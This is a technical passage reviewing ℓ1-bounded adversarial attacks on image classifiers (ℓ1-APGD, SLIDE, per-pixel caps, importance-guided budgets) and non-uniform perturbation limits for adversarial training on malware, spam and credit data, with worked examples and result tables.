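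Sorting is the slowest part, so the time grows as d log d, the same rate as for standard methods of projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone. In Croce and Hein's tests, 100 steps of their attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 27 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for SLIDE.

Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010) had already solved this projection problem for general lower and upper bounds in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, with signal transmission and food distribution as their examples. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the list at its median instead of sorting it, so its running time grows linearly with the number of elements. It projected a vector with a million elements in about 0.22 seconds. Because the method accepts any bounds, an attacker can also add a per-pixel cap by narrowing each interval, as Shirian and colleagues did in 2026.

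### Why the steepest step changes many pixels

The range also affects which step an attack should take. With only an ℓ1 budget, the best step on a linear score changes just the value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this inefficient in an iterative attack, so for speed they designed SLIDE to move the 1% of values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount.

The pixel range usually makes the one-pixel step impossible. No value can change by more than 1, so using a full budget of 12 requires changing at least 12 values. Croce and Hein showed that the steepest allowed step changes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out, which may leave the last one partway. For the three pixels above, with weights (2, 1, 0.5), this rule gives (0.1, 0.4, 0).

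If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value can move 0.5 on average in either direction before it reaches a bound. A budget of 12 then covers roughly 24 full moves, and the exact expected number of changed values is 24.67, under 1% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. This number depends on the budget and hardly at all on the size of the image. Pixel values in real photographs are not spread so evenly, and the number varies with the picture. In a picture made up only of pure black and white, each value that can move moves by 1, so the step changes exactly 12 values.

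This result supports SLIDE's use of many values but not its fixed percentage. When Croce and Hein tried five percentages on 12 models, the default of 1% worked best on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one.

### ℓ1-APGD step by step

Steps that change only 25 values would make slow progress in an attack of 100 iterations. Croce and Hein therefore designed ℓ1-APGD, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, to start with broad steps and narrow them as it goes:

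1. Begin with steps that change a fifth of all values, about 614 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and with a step size equal to the whole budget. With a budget of 12, each chosen value moves by about 0.02.
2. At every iteration, compute the gradient and pick the values where it is largest. Move them by equal amounts in the direction that raises the loss, then apply the exact projection. Keep a record of the perturbation with the highest loss so far.
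3. After every 4% of the iterations, count how many values the best perturbation changes. Divide by 1.5 to get the number of values that the next steps will change.
4. At the same time, compare this number with the previous one. If it has dropped by more than 5%, reset the step size to the full budget and continue from the best perturbation. Otherwise divide the step size by 1.5, but never go below a tenth of the budget.

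If the best perturbation changes 600 values, for example, the next steps change 400. A step that changes fewer values moves each of them further, so the search gradually shifts from small changes across the picture to large changes in a few places. By the end, the average step on CIFAR-10 changed roughly 24 values, close to the number predicted for the steepest step, although the algorithm doesn't aim for that number.

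ℓ1-APGD has no settings for the user to tune, and its schedule adapts to the number of iterations available. On the two models whose results Croce and Hein plotted, 25 iterations of ℓ1-APGD did better than 100 iterations of either older attack. The exact projection explains only part of this gain. Adding it to the older attacks improved them slightly, but they remained much weaker than ℓ1-APGD, so the changing step width and step size also matter.

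### What the new attack did to earlier results

Croce and Hein combined ℓ1-APGD with other attacks to make ℓ1-AutoAttack, a fixed test in the style of AutoAttack. It runs ℓ1-APGD five times with each of two losses, along with FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack is a black-box method that makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack, so it needs no gradients.

They applied it to models whose original papers had reported robustness under an ℓ1 budget. Two of these, AVG and MSD, came from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. AVG was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, and MSD on a single attack that chose the most damaging of the three kinds of step at each iteration. Madaan, Shin and Hwang also trained a model against all three norms, and Xu and Yang trained one for robustness under a cap. The table gives robust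 accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12. The last row is for a model that Croce and Hein trained on perturbations from ℓ1-APGD.

| Model | Original paper | SLIDE, 10 runs | ℓ1-APGD, 10 runs | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 54.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| MSD | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
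| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | – | 65.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 |

For the first three models, the earlier figures were 3 to 7 points too high. The models' ranking stayed the same, though AVG's lead over MSD shrank from 1 point to 0.3. Xu and Yang's figure was off by far more, but SLIDE alone would have revealed most of that error.

Other strong attacks could also have found most of the failures that had been missed. When Croce and Hein pooled the successes of five older attacks, AVG's robust accuracy fell to 47.3% and MSD's to 46.8%, almost the same as under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The pooled attacks used more than twice as much computation. The main advantage of ℓ1-APGD is therefore that it comes close to the best known result on its own, with little computation and no tuning. With a single run of 100 iterations, it beat every other attack on 11 of 12 models.

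The exception was a model by Xiao and colleagues whose design hides useful gradients. Its robust accuracy was 41.4% under ℓ1-APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE, and 20.2% under Square Attack. Handling the bounds correctly can't help an attack that follows misleading gradients. Earlier versions of Square Attack clip each candidate to the pixel range, which worked poorly with an ℓ1 budget, so the ℓ1 version makes the perturbation three times larger and then projects it exactly.

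In 2026, researchers still use both ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE as reference attacks, and neither is always stronger. Shirian and colleagues ran both without a cap on a vision transformer, which classifies an image by processing it as a sequence of patches. SLIDE succeeded on 71.1% of images and ℓ1-APGD on 63.5%. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, ℓ1-APGD did better, succeeding on 96.0% of images compared with 90.8% for SLIDE. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that ℓ1-APGD accounts for the image range during the search, while ordinary APGD relies on clipping. This difference matters most for budgets, since clipping is already exact under a cap.

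### Training on the older attack and the new one

The choice of attack made an even larger difference in adversarial training. Earlier training on plain ℓ1 attacks had produced models with low robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a model trained only on an ℓ1 attack had 7.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 12, much lower than that of models trained on several norms.

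Croce and Hein saw the same failure when they trained a network with ten steps of SLIDE per image. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. The network had learned to resist SLIDE's perturbations but not others within the same budget. Increasing the share of values that SLIDE changed from 1% to 5% prevented the collapse, but final robust accuracy was only around 50%.

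Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD remained stable. The model labelled 87.1% of ordinary test images correctly and had 60.3% robust accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The five older attacks together lowered its robust accuracy to 59.7%, so the model may have adapted slightly to the attack it trained on. It was still 7.9 points ahead of the next best model.

Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE fails in training because its perturbations all change a similar number of values, which leaves much of the allowed set unexplored. ℓ1-APGD varies that number from image to image and during the search, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variation from that of the exact projection. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen models overfit to a fixed percentage, so they chose the percentage at random and took 20 steps.

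### Starting with three times the budget

The version of ℓ1-APGD in the table spends most of its time outside the allowed set. For the first 30% of its iterations it uses three times the budget, for the next 30% twice the budget, and for the last 40% the true budget. With a budget of 12 and 100 iterations, that means 30 iterations at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Each phase starts from the previous result, projected exactly onto the smaller set. The pixel range applies throughout. Only perturbations from the last phase count, so the attack gains no extra power under the threat model. (In training, Croce and Hein used the simpler version, which keeps to the true budget from the start.)

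They reason that the best perturbations probably lie on edges or corners of the allowed set, where only a few values change. An attack restricted to this set may need many iterations to reach the right edge or corner, because once it has used the whole budget, it can increase one change only by reducing others. With a larger budget, the same perturbation no longer uses the whole budget, so the attack can try several changes together before dropping any. Tightening the budget then subtracts the same amount from every change that isn't held at a bound, which removes the smallest changes and keeps the largest.

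An example with two black pixels shows how this can help. Suppose the attacker can raise them by a and b, with a total budget of 1, and the loss rises by a² + b + b²/2. Raising only the first pixel gives a loss of 1, while raising only the second gives 1.5, the maximum. A search that starts at (0.8, 0.2) will go to (1, 0), because the first pixel has the larger gradient there. It gets stuck at (1, 0) because moving a little of the budget to the second pixel would lower the loss, even though moving all of it would raise the loss.

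With a budget of 2, the same search can raise both pixels fully and reach (1, 1). Projecting back to a budget of 1 gives (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.875, lower than where the first search stopped. But there the second pixel has the larger gradient, so the search continues to (0, 1), where the loss is 1.5.

Starting with a larger budget can also make the result worse. If the first term is 2a⁴ instead of a², the direct search still ends at (1, 0), which is now the best point, with a loss of 2. The search that starts with twice the budget again comes back to (0.5, 0.5), moves to (0, 1) and ends with a loss of 1.5. Whether the larger starting budget helps therefore has to be tested. In Croce and Hein's plots for two CIFAR-10 models, the version that started with a larger budget did better than the one that stayed within the final budget throughout, and a few iterations in the last phase were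 enough to beat the older attacks.

### Loosening a cap again and again

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, applied a similar idea to attacks under a cap. Their attack tries several wrong labels in turn, running up to 150 iterations for each in blocks of 30. For the first third of each block, it raises the cap by the current step size. It then restores the true cap, except in one iteration two thirds of the way through the block, when it lowers the cap by the step size to push the search back towards the original image. The step size halves with each block.

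For a true cap of 8/255, the loosened caps in the five blocks are 12/255, 10/255, 9/255, 8.5/255 and 8.25/255. The search therefore exceeds the true cap by at most 50%, compared with 200% in ℓ1-APGD, but it does so repeatedly. After every iteration, the attack also clips a copy of the perturbation to the true cap and tests it, so it can stop when the clipped copy succeeds, even if the unclipped perturbation is still over the cap.

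Pan and colleagues argue that loosening the cap can provide a better starting point for the search under the true cap and lets the search leave a local peak. They also suggest that adversarially trained models may be vulnerable to temporarily larger perturbations, since their training covers only those within the cap. Their argument that the loosened box has a vastly greater volume is weaker, because the final perturbation must still fit within the true cap and a larger space can be harder to search.

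They tested the attack on 105 defended models from RobustBench. It reduced robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, though the differences were mostly small. For the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%. On average, the attack used about 38 times fewer forward passes, which compute the model's scores, and 16 times fewer backward passes, which compute gradients.

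Loosening the cap contributed little to the attack's overall strength. Removing this mechanism and changing nothing else raised robust accuracy on six leading models by only 0.12 to 0.27 points. The attack still needed it to beat AutoAttack, because without it the attack matched AutoAttack on one of the six models and did slightly worse on the other five. Adding the same mechanism to AutoAttack's gradient search lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 points on one model and 0.05 on another.

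On a few images, success does seem to depend on it or on some other feature of the new attack. On one model, AutoAttack had failed on 18 images where Pan and colleagues' attack had succeeded. They reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds, and it failed every time on 10 of them.

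## A cap on each pixel added to a total budget

A total budget lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels, and such changes are often easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019) addressed this in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* by giving each pixel its own bounds, based on how much the image varies around it. Two studies from October 2026 add caps to an ℓ1 budget. One measures how much of an attack's success remains under a cap, and the other examines where the attacker should use the capped budget.

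### Bounds that follow the image's texture

Under the budget in the 2019 paper, the attacker may change at most k pixels, each by any amount that stays in the pixel range. Croce and Hein's black-box attack, CornerSearch, first tries extreme colours on each pixel separately, then combines random selections of the changes that worked best. On a standard CIFAR-10 network it had to change a median of two pixels, but the changed pixels usually had a completely different colour from their neighbours.

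Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, had suggested putting the same cap on every pixel to make such changes less visible. Croce and Hein object that this cap would have to be very small, because people notice almost any change in an area of even colour, such as the sky. They tie the bounds to the image instead. For a greyscale picture the bounds are

ℓ_i = max(−κσ_i, −x_i) and u_i = min(κσ_i, 1 − x_i),

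where κ sets the overall strength and σ_i measures local variation. To find σ_i, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result. If the deviations are 0.09 and 0.04, σ_i is 0.2, and with κ = 0.8 the pixel can move by up to 0.16.

Taking the smaller deviation protects straight edges. A pixel on a vertical edge may differ sharply from the pixel to its left, but if it matches the pixels above and below, σ_i is zero and the attacker can't change it. σ_i is also zero in flat areas, so the attacker can't change those pixels either. In colour pictures, the three channels of a pixel must also change together, by amounts proportional to σ_i and to their original values. The attacker therefore changes the pixel's brightness more than its colour, and chooses one number per pixel instead of three.

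These bounds made the attack much harder. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 88% accuracy, CornerSearch cut robust accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels, with no limit on how much each pixel changed. With the local bounds and κ = 0.4, it left robust accuracy at 52.4% even though it could change 100 pixels. A white-box version based on projected gradient descent cut robust accuracy to 27.6%, but its changes were easier to see. Croce and Hein judged visibility from example pictures and did not test it with viewers.

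### Lowering one cap under a fixed ℓ1 budget

Shirian and colleagues put the same cap on every value, counting a pixel's three colours separately. They keep the ℓ1 budget B fixed and lower the cap c from 1, where it has no effect, to 64/255 and then by halves to 2/255. At every step of an attack they project onto the budget, the cap and the pixel range together:

δ_i = clip(sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − λ, 0), ℓ_i, u_i).

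This is the exact projection used in ℓ1-APGD, but with narrower intervals. As before, v_i is the proposed change and λ is the common shrinkage. The clip function limits a number to the interval from ℓ_i to u_i.

In the earlier example, three grey pixels have values (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the budget is 0.5, and the proposed change is (1.0, 0.6, 0). Without a cap, the projection gave (0.1, 0.4, 0). With a cap of 0.3 on each pixel, it gives (0.1, 0.3, 0). The clipped changes add up to only 0.4, so they don't need to be shrunk to fit the budget, and the attack can use the remaining 0.1 on the third pixel at its next step.

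A tighter cap forces the attacker to spread the budget over more values. Using a full budget of 4 requires changing at least 4 values without a cap, 64 with a cap of 16/255, and 510 with a cap of 2/255. The budget still limits the attack at the tightest cap, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 would require a budget of about 24.

The main measure is retention, an attack's success rate with a cap divided by its success rate without one. If an attack succeeds on 80% of images without a cap and 76% with one, its retention is 95%. For each combination of attack and model, Shirian and colleagues report the tightest cap they tried that kept retention at 95% or more.

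They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-L1, the ℓ1 version of the minimum-distance attack that tightens its norm limit after each success. The targets were six undefended networks: a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 labels), and a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR sets and 20 for ImageNet. Each attack ran once, for 100 steps. The table lists the selected cap in units of 1/255, then the success rates in percent without a cap and with the selected one.

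| Network | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 (96.0 → 92.7) | 32 (90.8 → 88.6) | 16 (96.0 → 92.3) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8 (96.9 → 93.0) | 32 (89.3 → 88.1) | 16 (96.4 → 95.0) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 (97.5 → 93.9) | 32 (93.3 → 91.8) | 8 (96.2 → 92.4) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2 (97.4 → 98.3) | 8 (91.4 → 87.3) | 2 (92.2 → 89.9) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 (89.0 → 85.0) | 8 (86.3 → 83.4) | 8 (89.7 → 88.8) |
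| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 (63.5 → 67.3) | 8 (71.1 → 68.3) | 16 (76.0 → 74.0) |

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's success. Median retention was 97%, partly because the selection rule excludes anything below 95%. The median cap, 8/255, is more informative because it shows that these attacks could do nearly as well without large changes to any value. Keeping 99% of the success required looser caps, with a median of 32/255 and five settings at 64/255.

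SLIDE's retention is harder to interpret than that of the other attacks. Its uncapped runs used its original shortcut projection, while its capped runs used the exact one. The exact projection may have strengthened the capped runs, hiding part of the loss from the cap.

The successful perturbations also looked different. At the selected caps, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. Effective support, which is the squared sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of their squares, nearly tripled. (If a perturbation changes n values by equal amounts, its effective support is n.)

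The capped attacks may have used less of the budget, so Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. For ℓ1-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the uncapped perturbations were much more concentrated at the same total, with a median peak of 0.457 and an effective support of 215, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 for the capped ones. The uncapped rerun also succeeded on 97% of these images, so both a concentrated and a spread-out perturbation would work on most of them.

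On the same network, the capped pictures were closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, which use trained networks to measure visual difference. With ℓ1-APGD at 4/255, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. The study did not test whether people could see the changes.

Doubling the budget allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and left the selected cap unchanged in the other eight. Shirian and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the attack more to redistribute. Success rates near 100% could also contribute, because an attack that is stronger than necessary on most images can be weakened without failing on many more of them.

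### Models trained to resist attacks

Results were less uniform for adversarially trained models. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE, again using budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. One was the network that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD, and another was MSD. The other two were XCiT transformers trained under a cap in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022). The table shows the tightest cap that kept 95% of each attack's success.

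| Model | Training | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 budget | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| MSD, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| XCiT, CIFAR-10 | cap | none sufficed | 64/255 |
| XCiT, ImageNet | cap | none sufficed | 4/255 |

On both XCiT models, every cap in the study reduced ℓ1-APGD's success by more than 5%. The models' training is a likely explanation. For ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues concentrated on changes of up to 4/255 per value. An attack capped at 4/255 stays inside the box that the model was trained to resist, and the ℓ1 budget restricts it further. With a budget of 20, the attack can change under 1% of the values in a 224 × 224 picture by the full 4/255. It has to make larger changes to a few values to get outside the box.

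SLIDE kept all of its success on the ImageNet XCiT at 4/255, which seems to contradict this, but it rarely succeeded even without a cap. It fooled the model on 44 of 731 images (6.0%), while ℓ1-APGD fooled it on 152 (20.8%). SLIDE probably succeeded only on the easiest images, for which small changes were enough. A tight selected cap can therefore mean either that the uncapped attack was weak or that the model can be fooled without large changes, and retention alone is not enough to tell which.

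### Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap

Shirian and colleagues compared clipping an ordinary ℓ1 attack after computing it with optimizing the attack inside the cap. They used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Optimized within the cap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7 | 92.2 | 45.5 |
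| FMN-L1 | 3.8 | 91.9 | 88.1 |

Both methods produce a perturbation that satisfies the same limits, but clipping leaves part of the budget unused, as it did with the pixel range. For the three grey pixels with weights (2, 1, 0.5), clipping the best uncapped perturbation to a cap of 0.3 lowers the gain from 0.6 to 0.5. The best perturbation within the cap is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which gains 0.55.

FMN-L1 probably suffered more because it looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and almost any cut makes that perturbation fail. ℓ1-APGD uses its budget to raise the loss as far as it can, which often leaves some margin.

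Modas and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in 2018 with no cap other than the pixel range. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values were outside the range, and clipping them cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping at every iteration did not help either. Their own attack, SparseFool, changes the value with the largest weight until the image reaches the approximate decision boundary or the value hits its bound. If the value hits its bound first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the value with the next largest weight. The method works with any lower and upper bounds, so the user can tighten them to make the changes less visible.

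### When a tighter cap raises the measured success

A cap only removes options, so the best uncapped attack can't do worse than the best capped one, but measured success rates were sometimes higher with a cap. The largest difference was on ViT-B/16, where ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, or 122 more of the 800 images.

The uncapped search must have missed many perturbations. A cap can help a search reach a higher loss. Suppose an attacker can raise two black pixels by a and b, with a total budget of 1, and the loss is a² + b + b². As in the similar example for ℓ1-APGD, a search that starts at (0.8, 0.2) gets stuck at (1, 0), where the loss is 1. With a cap of 0.7 on each pixel, the search can raise the first pixel only to 0.7 and puts the remaining 0.3 into the second. At (0.7, 0.3) the loss rises faster with the second pixel, so the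 search moves on to (0.3, 0.7), where the loss is 1.28. The best uncapped point, (0, 1), has a loss of 2, but the uncapped search never gets near it.

Shirian and colleagues tested whether more searching would close such gaps, though not on ViT-B/16. They used 700 ImageNet pictures that the ResNet-50 labelled correctly and ran ℓ1-APGD five times with different random seeds, both without a cap and with a cap of 64/255. For each image, they kept the perturbation with the highest loss.

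| Runs of ℓ1-APGD | No cap | Cap of 64/255 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 91.14% | 93.71% | 2.57 |
| 3 | 91.71% | 94.00% | 2.29 |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% | 2.00 |

The gap halved, so limited search explains at least part of it. After five runs, the capped attack still succeeded on 18 images where the uncapped one failed, compared with four the other way around. Since the capped perturbations are also valid without the cap, uncapped success on these images is at least 95.0%, not 92.43%. The gap for FMN-L1 showed no sign of narrowing with more steps. With 500 steps instead of 100, it still did 4.71 points better with the cap. Nobody has tested whether repeated runs would close the 15-point gap on ViT-B/16.

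These gaps also affect which caps are selected. On ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD's success rate at 4/255 was 67.25%. This passes the 95% rule because it is 106% of the uncapped rate, but it is only 85% of the 78.75% that the attack achieved at 32/255. The selected cap for this setting is therefore too tight if the aim is to preserve 95% of the achievable success.

### Where to spend the budget

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) keeps the limits fixed and changes how the attack distributes its budget. The budget allows an average change of 4/255 per value, or about 48 in total for a CIFAR-10 image. The caps vary by location and follow a bell curve with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255. Unlike Croce and Hein's texture-based bounds, these caps are random and do not depend on the image. Changing every value by its full cap would use about three times the budget, so the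 attacker has to choose how to distribute it.

The choice relies on an importance map. Before the attack starts, Shirian and Vadaei compute the gradient of the correct label's score at the original image. They average its absolute value over the three colours at each location, limit extreme values, and scale the result so that the map M has a mean of 1. The attack then maximises

loss(x + δ) + (s/B) · Σ_i (M_i − 1)|δ_i|,

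with a slightly smoothed absolute value. The number s, written λ in their paper, sets the strength of the added term. Suppose two values have importances of 1.5 and 0.5. Moving 0.01 of the change from the less important to the more important one raises the sum by 0.01. Changing every value by the same amount adds nothing, since M_i − 1 averages zero. The term changes only what the attack prefers, and the limits on the perturbation stay the same.

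They compared this attack with three others under identical limits, on ten defended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two were versions of APGD, the capped attack in AutoAttack. The third, PMA, maximises the probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the correct label. Each attack ran once, for 50 steps. The new attack had a higher success rate than the best of the three on all ten models. The smallest gain was 2.52 percentage points, from 30.83% to 33.35% on an XCiT for CIFAR-100, and the largest was 17.70 points, from 37.20% to 54.90% on an ImageNet model.

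The older attacks spread the budget almost evenly, putting about 11% of the total change into the most important tenth of locations. The new attack put 19% to 30% there. To test how much the map mattered, Shirian and Vadaei altered it on one model per dataset. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Map in the added term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 10.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
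| Importance map | 19.6 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| Smoothed importance map | 17.6 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled locations | 14.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Reversed order of importance | 14.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Importance map without subtracting 1 | 3.9 | 13.7 | 20.4 |

A shuffled map contains no information about which locations matter, yet it produced 31% to 43% of the full gain. On CIFAR-10, even a reversed map did about as well as a shuffled one. Much of the benefit therefore came from distributing the budget unevenly, regardless of which locations received more. But too much unevenness was harmful. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with s = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with s = 1, even though the perturbation kept shifting towards the important locations.

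Spreading changes evenly suits an attack with only a cap on each pixel. With a total budget as well, the steepest step that Croce and Hein derived changes only the values with the largest gradients. Under Shirian and Vadaei's limits, this step would push roughly a third of the values to their bounds and leave the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced the effective share of locations changed to 40%, from 84% under the version of APGD that maximises the ordinary training loss. It thus seems to correct the even spread that older attacks had carried over from the capped setting. However, the largest change on CIFAR-10 rose from about 11 or 12 steps of 1/255 to nearly 17, and the images looked less like the originals, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS.

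ℓ1-APGD already adapts how many values it changes, and Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that it remains stronger when adapted to their limits. They compared the two on one model per dataset.

| Model | Importance-guided attack | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 17.98% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 32.53% | 49.19% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.00% | 69.00% |

On these three models, the importance map raised success by 7 to 8 points over the best of the older attacks. Success was a further 15 to 33 points higher with ℓ1-APGD. Adding an importance term to ℓ1-APGD might improve it too, but the paper does not report trying this.

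The study uses caps that differ by location throughout but provides little information about them. Replacing them with a uniform cap of 12/255 left the success rates at 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on ImageNet. Removing the caps raised success to 40.4% on ImageNet but lowered it to 18.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop is another break in the nesting pattern, though it amounts to only 13 images in 1,000.

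The caps may still matter substantially on CIFAR-10 despite the result of this control, because the importance-guided attack evidently could not use the freedom that removing them gave it. On the WideResNet-94-16, it succeeded on only 18.01% of images without caps, while ordinary ℓ1-APGD reached 84.03% with a quarter of the budget.

ℓ1-APGD's success rate fell from 84.03% without caps to 32.55% with them. Shirian and Vadaei warn against attributing this fall to the caps alone, because the two runs had different budgets. But the capped run had the larger budget, about 48 compared with 12, and a larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack. The fall must therefore come from the caps or from a weaker search within them. The same reasoning applies on CIFAR-100, where success fell from 88.86% to 49.19%. On ImageNet, success rose from 44.50% to 69.00%, but the capped run's budget was roughly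 40 times larger, so the effects of the caps and the budget can't be separated.

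## Bounds that differ by feature and direction in malware, spam and credit data

All pixel values share one scale, and an attacker can usually brighten or darken any of them. The features of a loan application, a program or a social media account differ much more in scale and in how they can be changed. A loan application may list an age in years, a number of earlier credit applications and an amount in dollars, and limiting the change in each to 1 would allow changes of one year, one application or one dollar. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread, solves the problem of units but ignores which changes an applicant can make.

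Suppose an applicant's score on a lender's linear model must rise by 0.2 for approval. She can't change her age, and her number of earlier applications can only rise because the credit record keeps them all. She can raise or lower the amount she asks for by up to $6,000. The standard deviations of these three features are 10 years, 2 applications and $5,000. The table compares the real bounds with a cap of half a standard deviation on every feature.

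| Feature | Weight | Real bounds | Best real change | Gain | Best capped change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.02 | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0.10 |
| Earlier applications | −0.1 | 0 to +5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Amount ($1,000) | −0.05 | −6 to +6 | −6 | 0.30 | −2.5 | 0.125 |

The total gains are close, 0.30 with the real bounds and 0.325 with the cap, but most of the capped gain comes from impossible changes. Without them, only 0.125 remains, which is too little for approval, while an applicant under the real bounds is approved by asking for less money. A developer who trained the model against the capped attack would protect it from changes in age that nobody can make, but not from cuts of more than $2,500 in the amount requested.

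### Limits set from scale, importance and correlation

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) trains networks for such data by replacing the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. The matrix Ω rescales the changes to the features and may also mix them. If Ω is diagonal, each feature gets its own weight Ω_ii, and the ℓ∞ norm gives a box in which feature i can move by up to ε/Ω_ii in either direction. The paper uses the ℓ2 norm for training, under which a feature can move that far only if the others stay fixed.

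They tried several ways to choose Ω. Two set each feature's limit in proportion to its importance, measured by its correlation with the label or by its Shapley value, an estimate of how much the feature contributes to the model's output. If two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the label, the first may change three times as much. Training then concentrates on the features an attacker would gain most by changing. A third, the mask, sets the limit to zero for every feature an attacker can't change.

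The last choice accounts for both scale and correlation. It limits the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features. This distance is larger for changes that go against the way the features usually vary together. Take two features with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.12, while raising one and lowering the other gives 2.24, so under the same limit an attacker can change both features twice as much with the correlation as against it. In German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, credit amount and payment duration have a correlation of 0.62. A box bounds each feature separately, so it can't account for this correlation. Erdemir and colleagues computed Σ either from all the training data or only from the class that attackers imitate, such as benign files.

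All these limits differ by feature but not by direction, since δ and −δ have the same norm. Only the mask encodes what an attacker can do.

Erdemir and colleagues used projected gradient descent to generate perturbations for training. Whenever a step exceeded the limit, they scaled the whole perturbation down by a single factor to fit. With unequal weights, a nearer allowed perturbation usually exists, so this is not a true projection. They perturbed only inputs from people with a motive to evade the model, namely malware authors, bad credit risks and spammers. They chose ε separately for each method so that the average ℓ2 norm of the training perturbations was about the same across methods.

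### Results against uniform limits

The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each model still detected. For the two limits, it gives the best result over all perturbation sizes tried in training. The last column leaves out the mask.

| Data | Ordinary training | Uniform limit | Non-uniform limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| PDF malware | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
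| German Credit | 60.0 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Twitter spam | 17.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 |

The advantage was sometimes larger at equal perturbation sizes. For example, at an average size of 0.3, the spam detector caught 58.3% of attacks after uniform training and 69.4% after training with the Mahalanobis limit. But in one spam setting with a size of 0.7, uniform training did slightly better than training with the Mahalanobis limit based on legitimate accounts.

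The credit result is weak evidence. Before any adversarial training, the network labelled only 69.7% of ordinary applicants correctly. Approving every applicant would be right about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. The test had 155 attacked applications, so a difference of 0.7 points is about one application.

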